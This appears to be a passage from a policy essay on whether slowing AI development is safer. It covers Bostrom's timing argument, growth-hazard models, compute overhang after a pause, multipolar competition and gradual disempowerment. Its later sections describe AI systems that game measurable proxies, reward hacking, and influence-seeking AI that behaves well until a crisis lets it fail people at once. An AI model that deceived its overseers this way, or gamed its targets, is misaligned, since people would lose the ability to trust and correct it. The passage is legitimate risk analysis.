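Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much stronger case for haste by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. For them, ordinary death is a large state risk. He puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years, which implies a risk of death of roughly 2.5% a year. In the example above, someone who wanted only to survive the transition would wait less than two years.

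He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He assumes that if it succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Three per cent of 1,400 is 42, so even a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would slightly lengthen the average life.

When Bostrom accounts for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually a few years. He would often place this delay after developers have built a system capable of general intelligence but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. The most productive period might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly quick progress. In many of his scenarios, it is worth hurrying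 through the earlier years to reach this point.

His plan hardly supports a disorderly transition, because it needs somebody who can stop at exactly the moment when a rival would gain most by carrying on. If developers hurry through the earlier years and then cannot stop, they take on all the added risk and lose most of the benefit.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but counting them changes the answer a great deal. Deaths from old age do not threaten humanity's survival, so the 2.5% hazard no longer counts, and only the much smaller risk of a general catastrophe remains. Bostrom acknowledges that better medicine would also weaken his argument. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, he thinks a 50-year delay might be reasonable.

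Bostrom's simplest calculation also gives the same score to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that implication. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, but Häggström, who is 58, thinks the race threatens his chance of reaching 65.

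### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speed without giving special weight to anyone now alive. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Every society that keeps developing has to pass through the same dangerous levels, and the total risk depends on how long it spends at each one. If the hazard at those levels is 0.2% a year, spending 50 years there adds a risk of nearly 10%, and spending 25 years adds about 5%. Stopping halfway is the worst choice, since any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

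This only helps if safer levels lie ahead. To explain why they might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in wealth:

hazard = a constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. The exponent α determines how quickly technology adds danger, and β determines how much safety people gain by giving up consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. If β is larger than α, and the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard first rises and then declines towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Pollution, for instance, often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

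In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then falls, giving humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If ten more years of preparation would make superintelligence even two percentage points safer, the delay would be well worth it.

Their results are less favourable to speed for step risks. Suppose development goes twice as fast, so that people spend half as long on each dangerous experiment. The total risk stays the same if the yearly hazard doubles, but it doubles if the hazard quadruples. With good policy, faster development can still be safer when one precaution covers several experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, but not when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. For AI, there is good reason to expect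 the hazard to more than double, because people have half as long to notice and repair each fault before more capable systems arrive.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this to mean that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for a finite safest rate, so growth can also be too fast. The result is a good argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't settle whether AI in 2026 is moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

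One of the two assumptions that matter most when applying the model to AI is that all technologies, including defences, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A takeoff looks more like this counterexample than like balanced growth, because AI companies can move much faster than legislatures.

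When they add policy to the model, they also assume that governments choose it well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent the extra spending on safety. It adds that developers might lock in an AI's values before anyone realises that growth is making the world more dangerous, and the AI might then underestimate the danger.

There is also little evidence for the hazard formula itself, an objection that *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* raised against an earlier version. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought stagnation might be better if the hazard is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that stagnation cannot keep humanity safe forever, but it might do so for a long time. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving another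 thousand years.

### What happens when a pause ends

A pause might also make the later transition more abrupt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the scenario people usually worry about, in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chip-makers would keep improving their products during the ban, so once it ended, developers could immediately train AI with much more computing power than before.

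The effect of a five-year pause depends on whether developers then resume at the old pace or catch up with the old trend, which is one of the questions in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Resuming at the old pace would leave all later progress five years behind. If developers instead caught up in six months, they would make five and a half years of progress in that time, eleven times the normal pace.

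Even a complete catch-up would not make the pause useless. Suppose AI would become dangerous in three years without the pause and in a little more than five with it. People gain over two years to prepare, but they then pass through the dangerous stage eleven times as fast, without having spent those years getting used to the intermediate models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. In this example the pause could be either, depending on how well people use the two years.

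History offers little support for the worry. AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after an interruption and found none. The nearest cases in a LessWrong discussion of its post were land speed records, where the catch-up did not last, and possibly the American navy between the world wars. This is only moderately reassuring, because hardly any technology has had to stop while its most important ingredient kept getting cheaper.

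A ban on training larger models would probably also slow the improvement of chips. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. That estimate is probably too high, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to pay for better chips, although they would still want some to serve their existing customers.

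Large computing centres also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a centre and using it. On present trends a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035. Construction delays are less of an obstacle to catching up after a pause, because a company can devote more of its existing computers to a single training run. Forecasters expect Anthropic to recover most of its six-week delay for much the same reason.

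The size of an overhang depends on what governments pause. If they ban only the largest training runs, companies can keep collecting chips and improving their methods in small experiments. A limit on computers would hold back both. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that spending on computing power also produces better algorithms, so in their model AI's capabilities grow in proportion to the growth of computing power. A pause on software alone could be the worst choice. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows how pausing improvements in software efficiency can make the eventual takeoff faster, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when it begins.

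### A long contest between many powers

A slower takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought a slower takeoff might allow better control but would make a multipolar outcome more likely, which he considered bad. In a multipolar outcome, several powers of comparable strength reach superintelligence and none can rule the others.

The obvious danger is war between rival armed powers. This is a state risk, meaning that it lasts as long as the rivalry does. If there is a 1% chance each year of a war that nobody survives, the chance of one within 50 years is 39%.

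Peaceful competition could also harm people. Suppose two powers are run mostly by machines, and each could double its economy every year by reinvesting everything. One spends 10% of its output on its human population and grows by 90% a year, while the other spends 20% and grows by 80%. After 50 years, the first economy is about 15 times as large as the second. The second power may have to cut spending on its people or accept its rival's dominance, even if neither government wants to neglect its population.

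One answer is that this stage may not last. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a slow transition to produce a balance of power "at least for a while", but thinks a singleton is plausible in the long run. Unlike a human king, who has to worry about rebellious servants, a machine can reprogram its servants to want to obey. A slow transition at least gives rivals time to form a singleton by agreement, although people have to survive the contest until then.

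Brown gives the other answer, that many powers may be safer than one. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, warns against safety measures that reduce competition between AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a privileged few. Its author thinks that a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group would be bad even if people were well off. The AI Futures Project's plan for a long delay takes this worry into account. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

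As with Brown's community of equals, this works only if the powers can restrain one another. If they can't, a slow takeoff adds participants to an arms race and prolongs it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a war. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a failure that begins when AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure. Reported crime is much easier to measure than actual safety, and customers' stated satisfaction is much easier to measure than how well they live. A police force that trains its AI to reduce reported crime may get a system that discourages people from reporting it. As such systems take over more work, the official figures keep improving while people understand less of what is happening. By the time people want to change course, the institutions they would need are already pursuing the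 wrong targets.

Christiano's essay also describes a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, lets many of them fail people at once. The slow version can happen even if AI systems don't seek influence. It resembles the reward hacking in OpenAI's tests, extended to businesses and governments.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave this worry a broader explanation. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because the institutions can't function if people refuse to do the work. AI could remove that dependence on people in three areas.

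Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If machines do nearly all the work, people lose their bargaining power as employees and, unless they have other income, their influence as customers. More of the economy can then consist of machines producing things for other machines.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike can bring down a government today because the power stations stop and the police may refuse to shoot. It would achieve little if machines ran the power stations and did the policing. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, like one that lives on oil, would have less reason to care what its citizens think.

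Culture has so far depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so ideas that quickly ruined the people who held them tended not to last. AI systems could come to produce and spread much of culture, and become many people's closest companions. Ideas could then succeed because they suit the AI systems that spread them, even if they are bad for people.

When people lose influence in one area, their losses in other areas become harder to reverse. People with less economic power find it harder to influence the state, and a state that no longer needs them has less reason to protect their income. Each decision to replace people with a machine can still look sensible on its own, because the machine is cheaper or better, and a company or country that refuses it falls behind.

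Critics have replied that all this is unlikely if AI does what its owners want, because a loyal, superintelligent adviser would warn people of the danger early and give them good advice on how to resist it. This serious objection suggests that the technical problem of making AI loyal matters more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. But knowing about a danger is not always enough to avoid it. An AI adviser might correctly tell a company that replacing all its staff will help to weaken everyone's political power, but that the company will go bankrupt if it is the only one to hold back.

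Another reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote and own property, and politicians court them, though they live in states that still depend on other people's work. Norway, perhaps a better example, was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, unlike many oil states. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the institutions that exist before it arrives may determine who benefits.

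It is not clear that slowness causes any of this. A fast takeoff could replace people in the same jobs within months and leave them no time to object. A stronger argument against a slow transition is that gradual loss may never produce the kind of shock that made Australia write new laws. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls existential risks that build up this way "accumulative" and those that strike suddenly "decisive". People have more time to respond to a slow transition, but without an obvious crisis they may have less reason to act.

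### Slow with an agreement and slow without one

Good coordination makes overhang and competition between powers much smaller problems, but exposure to other dangers and the gradual loss of influence are still real problems.

Limits on AI don't prevent ageing or asteroid strikes, and any delay they cause leaves more time for other disasters. If the hazard from other dangers is 0.1% a year, waiting until 2040 adds a risk of about 1.4%. At 3% a year, it adds about 34%. Coordination may lower the hazard itself, since countries that trust each other enough to inspect data centres are presumably less likely to start a nuclear war. Coordination would also let them keep sharing medical research and using existing AI, so other progress could continue while superintelligence is delayed.

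An overhang results mostly from poorly designed limits. To reduce the risk, governments can limit computing power as well as training, and raise the limits in steps rather than all at once. As *Cruxes for overhang* points out, what developers would do without the limits doesn't matter as long as the limits hold and nobody can evade them. The danger returns if an agreement collapses after ten years and every country rushes to use the chips it has accumulated. Coordination has to last, or at least end in an orderly way.

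An agreement also directly addresses the competition between powers, because rivals that enforce common rules no longer have to match each other's moves. But Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a strong apparatus of control and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. An authority able to find every secret data centre in the world could use the same powers to find its political opponents.

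Without coordination, a slowdown can make all four problems worse. Bostrom warns that a pause might push research towards less careful developers and less cooperative states, or exempt national security and so move the work into the military. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own plan puts international coordination first. Domestic regulation could be the only practical way to start, but one country would then slow down for a time while others did not, and a long period like that is much more dangerous than a short one.

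Gradual loss of influence is harder to prevent by treaty. Competition causes much of it, so an agreement would make it easier for a country to keep people in important jobs without falling behind, but its government would still have to want to keep them there. Governments could agree on a safe pace for AI, obey every limit, and still replace their tax officials, soldiers and judges with machines over thirty years, because machines were cheaper and nobody objected strongly enough to stop them.
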